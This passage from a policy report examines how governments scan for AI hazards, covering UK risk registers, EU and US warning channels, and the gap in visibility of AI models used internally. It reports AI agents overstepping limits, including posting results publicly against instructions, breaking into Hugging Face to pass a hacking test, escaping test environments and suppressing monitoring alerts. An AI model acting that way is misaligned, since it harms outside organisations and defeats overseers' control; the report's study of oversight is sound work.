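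The forum cannot make rules or fine anyone, so any change has to come from a member. Its clearest practical result is the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year pilot that its four members started in April 2024. A company whose product concerned at least two of them could get one joint, informal answer. There is much less evidence that joint scanning has changed a member's rules on AI agents. The ICO published a study of agentic AI in January 2026, but the study belongs to the ICO's own series on future technologies, and the ICO might well have written it without the forum. Members could settle the matter by recording whether a signal from another member prompted each change to their guidance.

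Australia has a similar body, the Digital Platform Regulators Forum, founded in 2022. Its members regulate competition and consumer protection, privacy, communications and media, and online safety. In 2023, it published working papers on algorithms and on large language models. The main difference from the British forum is that it has no financial regulator. It should be well placed to notice an agent that exposes children to harmful material, because Australia has a separate online safety commissioner, but less able to notice one that gives bad investment advice. The Dutch version, like the British one, includes a financial regulator.

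### What a joint scan can find

Joint scanning can detect a pattern too faint for any member to notice alone. Suppose each of the four British regulators normally receives two complaints a month about money-management apps, and one month each receives four. If complaints arrive independently, a regulator would receive four or more by chance in about 14% of months, so none has much reason to investigate. Together they have 16 complaints instead of the expected 8, and a total of 16 or more would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of months.

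This works only if the complaints are separate. An angry customer may write to all four regulators, so 16 complaints could come from four people. To check, the regulators need to compare names or details of the incidents, but the law makes this difficult.

Each regulator has its own secrecy rules. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 restricts what the FCA can disclose about firms and people, and the Enterprise Act 2002 does the same for the CMA. The Communications Act 2003 covers Ofcom and the Data Protection Act 2018 the ICO. Unlawfully disclosing protected information can be a crime. All four laws allow some sharing, for example to help regulators carry out their legal functions, but these exceptions are easier to use in an investigation than for an early suspicion. An official with two odd complaints may find it hard to explain which legal function sharing them would serve, so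 it is safest for her not to share them.

The financial law does not restrict summaries that cannot be used to identify a particular person or firm. Regulators can therefore share monthly totals fairly easily, which would be enough to notice the 16 complaints but not to find the duplicates. To find those, each regulator could remove names and record the same few facts about every complaint, such as the type of product, the date of the incident and the sum lost. Matching entries would suggest duplicates. If there are very few complaints, though, even those facts could identify someone.

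Supervisors have good reasons for the secrecy. Firms tell them about weaknesses partly because they trust supervisors not to pass the information on. If a bank thought that a note about a failed AI trial would reach three more regulators, it might stop volunteering such notes, and the scan would lose one of its best sources.

A joint scan can also find a hazard that no regulator is responsible for. If the household agent fails because of a fault in its underlying general-purpose model, each regulator can act against the app or the network in its own field, but none of the four oversees the model's overall safety. The FSB reports that financial authorities similarly struggle to monitor AI suppliers outside their legal reach. Britain has a partial remedy: the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which allows the Bank of England and the FCA to set requirements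 for the services it provides to financial firms. But designation takes time and requires evidence of dependence, so it suits an established cloud company better than a newly released model.

Mythos Preview showed the limits of these powers. Financial authorities could order banks to improve their defences, but they relied on Anthropic's consent to give banks time to do so. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the company had agreed to hold back the public release while officials studied the risks.

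## How scan results reach risk registers and policy

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, British financial officials already had a group to convene and rules to apply. Most signals arrive without such arrangements, so a scanning team has to find a department that will take responsibility for the problem, pay for a response and carry it out. In Britain, the main route is the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document that the government uses to plan for the most serious risks. The public version is the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026.

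### From a note to a score

Suppose a horizon scanner learns that two water companies let AI agents adjust their pumps overnight with nobody on duty. She sends a note to the ministry responsible for water. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk has a lead department, which assesses it and makes sure somebody plans for it. The ministry can then revise an existing risk register entry, propose a new one or drop the matter.

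If a department proposes an entry for the risk register, its officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For example, AI agents might stop the water supply to 300,000 people for a week. The officials score the scenario using the scales in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), and a panel of specialists with an independent chair challenges their work.

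| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. The likelihood covers the next two years for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, and the next five years for all other risks.

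Risks with equal scores can therefore differ in likelihood. A new pandemic and a cyberattack on water infrastructure are both rated 5–25% likely, but the pandemic is rated over five years and the cyberattack over two. If the yearly chance stays constant, 5–25% over two years becomes about 12–51% over five, so the cyberattack is more likely.

The two windows also suit AI badly. Officials use the two-year window for malicious risks because those can change quickly. The risk of AI accidents can change just as quickly, but an agent that stops the pumps by mistake would fall under the five-year window. A two-year window for both kinds of AI risk would make more sense.

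### Where AI appears in the register

The 2023 edition of the UK's National Risk Register was the first to feature AI, according to Tech Monitor. The Cabinet Office left chronic risks out of that edition because they needed a separate process. Chronic risks are long-term challenges that gradually weaken the economy or national security. The government now treats AI as a chronic risk, so none of the register's 95 entries gives AI its own likelihood or impact score.

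AI affects the scores indirectly. At each update of the register, the departments responsible for the entries must show how chronic risks such as AI could worsen the sudden events they plan for. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* cites the spread of more sophisticated AI as background to three new entries on cyberattacks against data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that all three have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, which can mean up to 200 deaths and hundreds of millions of pounds in costs. The scores don't show how much of that likelihood comes from AI.

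In November 2026, the NCSC said that Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). The register uses the same two-year period for cyberattacks, but the NCSC's warning doesn't give a probability, so an official could reasonably read it as support for the existing score or as a reason to raise it.

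None of the new entries the government has described concerns loss of control, in which AI systems evade human oversight. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include such scenarios. The reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), did not commit to including them, but cited the government's work on chronic risks and a separate AI risk register, which includes loss of control.

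The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) keeps that second register through its Central AI Risk Function, set up in autumn 2023. Ministers said in early 2024 that they would start publishing it that spring, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that reproduces parliamentary answers. *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2024), an answer given that December after a change of government, included no publication date and said ministers were considering how to engage the public. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed scenario could help an attacker. But the government already publishes scores for terrorist and nuclear risks, so it could probably publish the AI register's headings and scores too.

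### The chronic risks analysis

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, is its first assessment of long-term risks and covers 26 of them, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and AI. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science decided that probability-based scoring worked less well for problems that are continuous and affect many systems at once. They reviewed the literature, used scenarios and workshops to consider possible futures, and mapped how the risks could worsen one another.

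The entry on AI links it to fraud, organised crime, cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons, among other things. According to the entry, AI is expected to spread distrust through disinformation and help less skilled attackers in the short term. The entry lists job losses and an arms race between countries as longer-term uncertainties. The minister cited the analysis when answering a question about loss of control, which the entry doesn't discuss.

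These links are useful because they connect problems that different departments handle. In one example from the analysis, AI-designed ransomware becomes more common just as a skills shortage prevents firms from hiring people to defend against it. A cyber team and an employment team working separately could each miss how bad the combination would be.

But like scenarios without probabilities, the analysis can't help a minister choose between two programmes, such as one on AI and one on antimicrobial resistance. It is also a snapshot, and the government plans to publish the next one before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

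### Why likelihood is easier to score for floods

For a hazard that recurs at a steady rate, past events give a rough estimate of the likelihood:

chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−*n* × *w* / *T*)

Here *n* is the number of events in *T* years of records, and *w* is the number of years ahead. Three severe floods in 60 years imply a 22% chance of at least one in the next five years, which scores 4. The estimate is uncertain because there were so few floods, but its 95% interval runs from about 5% to 52%, so the score is almost certainly 4 or 5.

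Suppose that AI agents have run water pumps for two years without a disaster. The formula gives a likelihood of zero, but two years is too short to justify that. Even if such disasters happened 1.5 times a year on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in two years. The record is therefore compatible with every score from 1 to 5. The calculation also assumes a steady rate, which is doubtful because a company may replace the model behind its agents several times in those two years.

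Officials score some events that have never happened in Britain, such as a total failure of the electricity network. They can do this because engineers understand how the network works and other countries have had similar failures. The newest edition draws on the power cuts in Spain and Portugal in 2025. The incidents of summer 2026 provide some early evidence of this kind for AI agents, but they happened in testing and development environments, so they are little help in estimating how often an agent would fail at a water company.

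Expert judgement can fill part of the gap, but averaging can conceal disagreement. If one expert puts the chance of an event at 0.1% and another at 30%, the average is about 15%, which gives a score of 4, although the experts would have chosen 1 and 5. This matters for loss of control, because the House of Lords Library notes that experts disagree about when, if ever, its more active forms will become a significant risk. Publishing a range with the reasons for the disagreement would be better than leaving the event unscored.

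Choosing a worst-case scenario is also difficult, because officials can exclude "highly unlikely" extremes only if they have some idea of what is likely. They can also foresee a hazard but plan for the wrong form of it. Before COVID-19, officials based Britain's pandemic scenario on influenza. Their planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread. A plan for a cyberattack could fail in the same way if it assumes a human attacker who takes weeks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that an incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

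### From the 2023 papers to the safety institute

Some warnings reach ministers without going through a register. In October 2023, the British government published its first papers on the risks of frontier AI, a week before an international summit at Bletchley Park. Britain had an AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) within days of their publication, but the dates don't support the conclusion that the papers led to it.

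| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The government announces an expert taskforce on advanced AI models |
| June | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces that Britain will host a summit |
| 26 October | The government publishes the papers, and Sunak announces the institute |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place, and Sunak launches the institute |

The UK Government's papers on AI risks drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the engineering institution IET. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, by the Government Office for Science, carried a notice that it was not a statement of policy. A companion paper on security, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, looked only two years ahead, citing the difficulty of assessing such fast-moving technology.

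The summit was already scheduled when the papers came out, so their publication can't have caused it. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the institute would continue the existing taskforce's safety research and testing. The AI minister later said that the institute "grew out of the commitments made at Bletchley Park", which leaves out this earlier history.

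The papers may still have influenced the summit. Ministers could have seen drafts months earlier, and the published versions gave delegates a common account of the risks. The countries at Bletchley signed a declaration about misuse and loss of control, two of the dangers in the papers. But other governments had their own advisers, and the overlap doesn't show who borrowed from whom. Dated drafts and minutes of the ministers' meetings would be much better evidence.

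Ministers were evidently willing to act on a low probability. TechRound quotes the Government Office for Science's finding that many experts considered a threat to humanity to have "very low likelihood and few plausible routes". Creating an institute to study the danger was still sensible, because it cost little compared with the possible harm and could reduce the uncertainty.

### Channels in the EU, the United States and the UN

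Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send a reasoned "qualified alert" to the European Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to need stricter rules. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, test the model and, if necessary, require the developer to reduce the risk or restrict the model. The alert provisions were due to apply from August 2026.

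In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, including those from emerging technologies, pandemics and nuclear war. RAND, an American research organisation, published the resulting assessment in October 2024, and AI is one of the six hazards it covers.

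The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first findings on 1 July 2026. Its *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, from the economy to human rights, and warns that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Governments received it five days before they met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on governing AI.

| Channel | Who receives the warning | What follows |
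|---|---|---|
| British risk assessment | The lead department | The department must make sure that plans exist |
| EU qualified alert | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission may investigate, but does not have to |
| US catastrophic-risk assessment | Congress | Officials must write a strategy to protect civilians and test it in an exercise |
| UN panel's report | All governments | Governments discuss it |

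The EU alert is the only one of these channels tied directly to powers over an AI developer. That makes it the most promising channel for dealing with a dangerous new model, although its value depends on how quickly the panel gets evidence and whether the Commission responds. The American law has the strongest follow-up rules but requires a new assessment only every ten years, which is far too seldom for AI. The UN panel plans to publish annual reports and shorter briefs on fast-moving issues. These could help countries without their own testing institute, but no government has to act on them.

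### Why warnings fail to change anything

Like regulators, government departments can each assume that a signal is someone else's responsibility. Britain's Central AI Risk Function exists partly to prevent this. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024), the function identifies who should own each risk, while DSIT handles measures that cut across departments. This arrangement still depends on departments passing on what they know, but the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* only encourages them to keep a log of AI risks and share it with the central team.

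An official who owns a risk but has no budget can do little more than add a paragraph to an emergency plan. After the agent incidents of summer 2026, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a national response to agent incidents. That money lets the officials responsible hire people and buy equipment.

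Even a good programme may look like a poor investment to the minister who funds it. Suppose it costs £20 million and would prevent a £200 million loss that has a 4% chance of happening each year. Over ten years, the chance of the loss is 34%, so the expected saving is about £67 million. For a minister who stays two years, the expected saving is only £16 million, less than the cost. The Day review defines horizon scanning as looking beyond the Parliamentary term, so nearly all such benefits are credited to someone else.

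Many warnings also lack a trigger, a stated result that would oblige somebody to act. In a 2026 answer reported in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, UK ministers said they would legislate on AI where evidence showed serious gaps, but they didn't define a serious gap. In October, the government said it would look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

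The government could set a deadline and still work out the details with the operators who would have to report. It had some reason to want to consult them first, because a badly written duty could bury officials in trivial reports. But it could also agree some triggers now. For example, if AISI found that an open-weight model succeeded in half of its attempts to attack a simulated water company, the water ministry would have 30 days to make every company rehearse running its pumps by hand. If the attack never came, the country would have lost only the cost of the rehearsals. More expensive or irreversible measures should require stronger evidence.

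### Reducing vulnerability without waiting for probabilities

In late 2026, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé published *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a short guide for policymakers who can't estimate how likely an AI risk is. The three researchers, supported by Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, recommend that governments reduce vulnerabilities, stop harm from spreading and keep the ability to change course as they learn more. For instance, a water company can practise manual operation without knowing whether an AI attack has a 1% or a 20% chance of happening.

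As in Ansoff's approach to weak signals, the aim is to act before the evidence is clear, because clear evidence may come too late. The British register already follows similar logic in part, since the government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services.

The main objection to the advice to reduce vulnerability is that almost everything is vulnerable, and the advice includes no order of priority. Hospitals, banks, power stations and elections could all be made more robust against AI, but a government that spread its money evenly might protect all of them badly.

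A rough calculation answers part of this objection. A protective measure is worth its cost if:

chance that AI causes the loss > (cost / loss prevented) − chance that something else causes it

Suppose manual controls for a water network cost £5 million and would prevent a £100 million loss. If storms, faulty updates and ordinary criminals together have a 4% chance of causing that loss, the controls are worth buying if AI adds more than one percentage point. A system that detects only rogue AI agents, at the same price and with the same benefit, is worth buying only if the AI risk is above 5%. The manual controls should therefore come first, whatever the AI probability. This calculation assumes that the causes rarely coincide and that the controls work equally well against all of them.

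This approach favours measures that protect against several hazards, but some dangers are specific to AI, and officials still need at least a rough judgement of how likely those are. Officials who used only this approach could keep funding backup generators and never pay for research on controlling AI systems. A reasonable compromise is to fund the cheap general protections first and set aside a fixed part of the budget for severe AI-specific risks, even if their likelihood is disputed.

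A water company or a ministry also cannot fix some of the most important vulnerabilities itself. According to Narayan, the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 had met their countries' cybersecurity standards. He said existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, but the people who needed to apply them were those testing the agents, mostly inside AI companies.

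## What outside scanners cannot see inside AI companies

People who test AI agents inside a company often work with models that nobody outside it can use yet. This is internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, before or without public release. It leaves few public traces because customers can't complain about the model, journalists can't try it, and outside evaluators can't measure it unless the company gives them access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments generally can't see this use either, because most legal duties begin when a company releases a system.

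### How far behind outsiders are

If AI capability doubles at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the lead of a company's internal model over its newest public one:

lead = 2^(*m* / *d*)

*m* is the number of months the company keeps the model in-house, and *d* is the doubling time in months. Recent estimates of *d* are close to four months. The last column shows what would happen if the pace doubled.

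| Time kept inside | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times ahead | 2.8 times ahead |
| 6 months | 2.8 times ahead | 8 times ahead |
| 12 months | 8 times ahead | 64 times ahead |

For example, if the best public model can complete 40-hour tasks, a model six months ahead could complete tasks of about 113 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

An outsider who knows the delay can correct for it by extending the public trend a few months, as long as the delay stays constant. A changing delay is much more misleading. Suppose a company releases every model immediately in January, but by December it holds each one for six months before release. The public sees only six months of progress that year. If capability really doubles every four months, it will seem to double every eight, and a scanner could easily report a slowdown that never happened.

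### Apollo's warning in 2025

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) before most governments were discussing this problem. The paper argued that companies would have growing reasons to keep their best models to themselves. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more inside the company than on sale, and keeping it there also prevents rivals from using it or learning how good it is.

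There is limited evidence of how long AI companies have models before the public knows about them or can use them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and kept its Voice Engine model internal for more than a year. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

Stix and colleagues also expected internal models to have weaker safeguards. Researchers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply even with harmful requests. An internal model may have access to the company's code, computers and training data, and may be able to change the systems that monitor it. Staff might discover a dangerous ability only by using the model.

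The report concentrates on two dangers. A model that secretly pursued its own goals could influence the training of its successors, and a company could gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing. The report recommends testing models for deception before internal use, limiting who can use them, setting up internal oversight bodies, and preparing emergency plans with governments. It also recommends giving selected officials information about capabilities and safeguards, which matters most for horizon scanning.

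Much of this was speculation, as the report acknowledges. Companies have not stopped selling their best models, and Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing new ones throughout 2026. But the case for worrying about what models might do inside a company looks much stronger after that summer.

### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes problems with a model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. During limited internal use, the model took actions that OpenAI had not anticipated in its tests. It once published its results on the code-sharing site GitHub, although it had been told to post them only in the company's internal chat. In another case, it tried to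 obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

OpenAI paused access to the model, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session. It then restored limited access, several weeks before the public heard about the pause.

The company reran a small set of the earlier tasks and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity, including a failed attempt to access other employees' computing resources without a good reason. An outside reviewer might have rated that attempt as more severe.

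OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company should begin with limited, monitored use. This is a good reason to try a model internally before selling it, but it also means some of the most useful evidence about new hazards first appears inside the company, where outsiders cannot collect it.

### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally, with reduced safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were looking for answers that would help them pass a hacking test.

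| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour behind the break-in emerges in OpenAI's research environment |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 5 August | OpenAI presents a timeline at a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

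The May date comes from CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, which reports OpenAI's own findings. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

On 16 July, a scanner who read every public source could have learned of the attack, but had no good way to connect it to OpenAI for another five days. The earlier signs were available only inside the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several indications that its models were breaking out of test environments, and failed to act on them. Outsiders therefore lost about two months of possible warning, although OpenAI's staff did not use that time either.

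The independent account has the same gap. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, to examine only 7 to 13 July. The public depends mostly on OpenAI for what happened in May and June.

Anthropic was also affected. It disclosed that Claude models had left supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that these breaches involved three organisations and dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest about three months after it happened.

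California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November and has called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). According to the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. The figure of 80 is an allegation, and the incidents may vary greatly in severity. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents, some of which may become public.

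### What the law requires

Three sets of rules matter most for the leading American developers.

| Law | Information about internal use | Deadline for reporting incidents | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Risk summaries for the state, normally every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Safety frameworks with redactions, and anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
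| New York, from January 2027 | Rules largely modelled on California's | 72 hours | Safety frameworks with redactions |
| European Union | Mainly covers models that also reach the EU market | Without undue delay | Little, because most reports go to the Commission's AI Office |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act goes furthest in covering companies' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. A horizon scanner in another government can therefore read how a company plans to assess its internal models but not what it found.

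The Act's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that the Act did not require a report.

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market. It also largely leaves out models that a company uses only for its own processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A voluntary code of practice calls for developers to assess risks during development too. But a model that an American company keeps in-house could still fall outside the EU's rules.

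Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed laws in America and Europe and found that the word "deploy" could often include internal use. Regulators or courts would have to adopt that reading, so it is not a reliable safeguard. California's Act defines deployment as making a model available to others and covers internal use separately, which avoids the question. Other legislatures could copy this approach.

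### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of their own employees. The two companies have carried this out quite differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First agreement with broad or scoped access | METR, announced on 15 October | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, announced on 16 November |
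| People and time | Six METR employees | Six people from Apollo for four months, and a team from Transluce for six weeks |
| Access | Broadly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and staff, agreed for each assessment |
| Publication | No prior approval, with limited redactions | Reports with redactions of confidential information, and different terms for each assessor |

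CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the permitted redactions include customer data and certain details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms come close to the September promise, but METR was the only evaluator with this level of access. Others, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

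Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator is less reassuring. In September, it named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI's programme falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls it much more restrictive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the assessors can't read the company's internal chat and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company, which are the results outsiders most need.

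Apollo's assessment will probably be the most useful for horizon scanning. It covers internal deployment and whether models have tried to undermine their own controls or those of their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team may explain publicly what limited its work, but can report what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team finds independent evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI will choose which employees the team can speak to.

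Even generous access can leave evaluators with too much to read. If *q* is the share of an agent's sessions that contain a dangerous action and an evaluator reads *n* sessions at random, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If one session in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who reads 2,000 sessions has only an 18% chance of finding a dangerous one. A 95% chance requires reading about 30,000. METR and Redwood therefore gave much of their analysis of the Hugging Face incident to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents' output was often wrong or incomplete.

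That investigation also shows why longer visits matter. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They noticed gaps in the transcripts they were given, and received a more complete set only on the last visit. They stood by their findings, but said that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and edited the report. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission has a reason to soften its wording, even if no contract requires it. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure.

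### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A duty to report incidents applies whichever evaluators a company invites, but it depends on the company noticing the incident. In the Hugging Face case, a 15-day deadline starting from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July would have ended on 4 August. OpenAI had already told the public two weeks before that, so a shorter deadline would have gained almost nothing.

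A duty to report near misses could have achieved much more. If OpenAI had told a government office in May that its agents were getting around test restrictions, officials could have asked other companies to check for the same behaviour. To keep out trivial reports, the rule might cover only cases where a model gets past a security boundary, reaches an outside system or interferes with its monitoring.

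Employees can report what their company misses or hides. California's Act protects staff responsible for managing serious risks if they report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can investigate. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators among those recipients.

This limit became important in October, when OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni, a co-author of Apollo's 2025 report, said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Still, other employees may now hesitate to tell an embedded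 evaluator something awkward. Protecting good-faith disclosures to approved evaluators would make both remedies work better.

### What outsiders can still learn

Outside scanners can still see some of what the companies do. A company can't easily hide a giant data centre from its electricity supplier, and it has to recruit engineers and raise money. Researchers publish papers, former employees talk and journalists obtain leaked memos. Even OpenAI's paused model left public evidence. OpenAI announced the model's mathematical result, and several participants in a public coding contest saw the results it had posted to GitHub and used them in their own entries. A scanner who followed that contest might have realised that an unreleased OpenAI model was doing unusually good research.

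Outside scanners can learn more from these sources about the size of a company's effort than about how its models behave. Even the contest entry looked like an ordinary research contribution until OpenAI explained that the model should not have posted it. Leaks can fill such gaps, but scanners can't rely on them arriving in time.

Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Reuters reports that they fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Customer data need protection, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help an attacker. Stix and colleagues themselves praise OpenAI's caution in holding back Voice Engine while it worked on safeguards. Forcing companies to release models sooner would shorten the delay but would also make dangerous models available before their makers had fixed them.

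Most of these reasons justify withholding designs, training methods and technical details of attacks. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the date staff started using a new model, its results on standard tests and the number of serious incidents. A company could give these facts to AISI or a similar body in confidence within a month. Officials could then measure the delay between internal use and release and notice if it began to grow.

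## What scanning programmes caught and missed

Many AI hazards developed in public, so scanning programmes can compare old warnings with what happened, though few do. Outside scanners can't fairly be blamed for missing what AI companies kept hidden. Wintle and colleagues write that attempts to check whether scans identify emerging issues are rare, and that nobody has tested how much scans influence policy.

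### A test for old warnings

Dated documents can answer four questions about a warning:

- Did the scanners name the hazard specifically enough that they could have been wrong?
- How long before the harm did they name it?
- How highly did they rank it?
- Did anybody who could reduce the harm act on the warning?

A warning has to be specific, such as "Criminals will copy a manager's voice to order a payment." "Criminals will use AI" is too vague, because almost any crime involving a computer would confirm it. Whether a warning comes early enough depends on how long the response takes. If a bank needs 12 months to change how it approves payments, a warning 13 months ahead leaves it one month to decide.

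Hindsight makes old warnings look better than they were, because a reader who knows what happened will notice the warnings that came true and skip the rest. One person can reduce this bias by copying out every warning in a document before a second person looks up the outcomes.

Successful prevention can make a scanning programme look less precise than it is. Suppose a programme flags 20 hazards, and 8 of them would do serious harm if everyone ignored them, so its precision is 40%. If officials prevent 4 of the 8, an outsider counts only 4 hits, and precision seems to fall to 20%. Evaluators can partly correct for this by looking for failed attempts, such as fraudulent payment orders that a bank's new checks stopped.

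### Ten years of conservation issues

In *Ten Years On* (2019), Sutherland and colleagues reviewed how the 15 topics from their first conservation scan, held in 2009, had developed. They counted the scientific and news articles that mentioned each topic before and after the scan, and scored the change in its importance.

Five of the 15 topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had minor effects and three had not emerged. Precision was 33% if only widespread effects count, or 73% if moderate ones count too. With so few topics, the lower figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 62%. The team also graded its own work, and article counts measure attention more than damage.

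The best evidence that the scan was early comes from a 2010 survey of about a dozen conservation organisations. Wintle and colleagues report that 77% had not heard of microplastics as an environmental issue, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat, and 31% had not heard of using mobile phones to collect environmental data. The exact figures mean little because each organisation accounts for about eight percentage points, but most of these specialists were clearly unaware of microplastics, a hazard that became a mainstream concern within ten years.

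The review did not look for misses. To find them, somebody would have to list the issues that mattered most to conservation in 2019 and check which were absent from the 2009 scan. If the organisers kept a list of the rejected issues, it would also show whether the experts had voted down a missed issue or never thought of it.

### False alarms in health scanning

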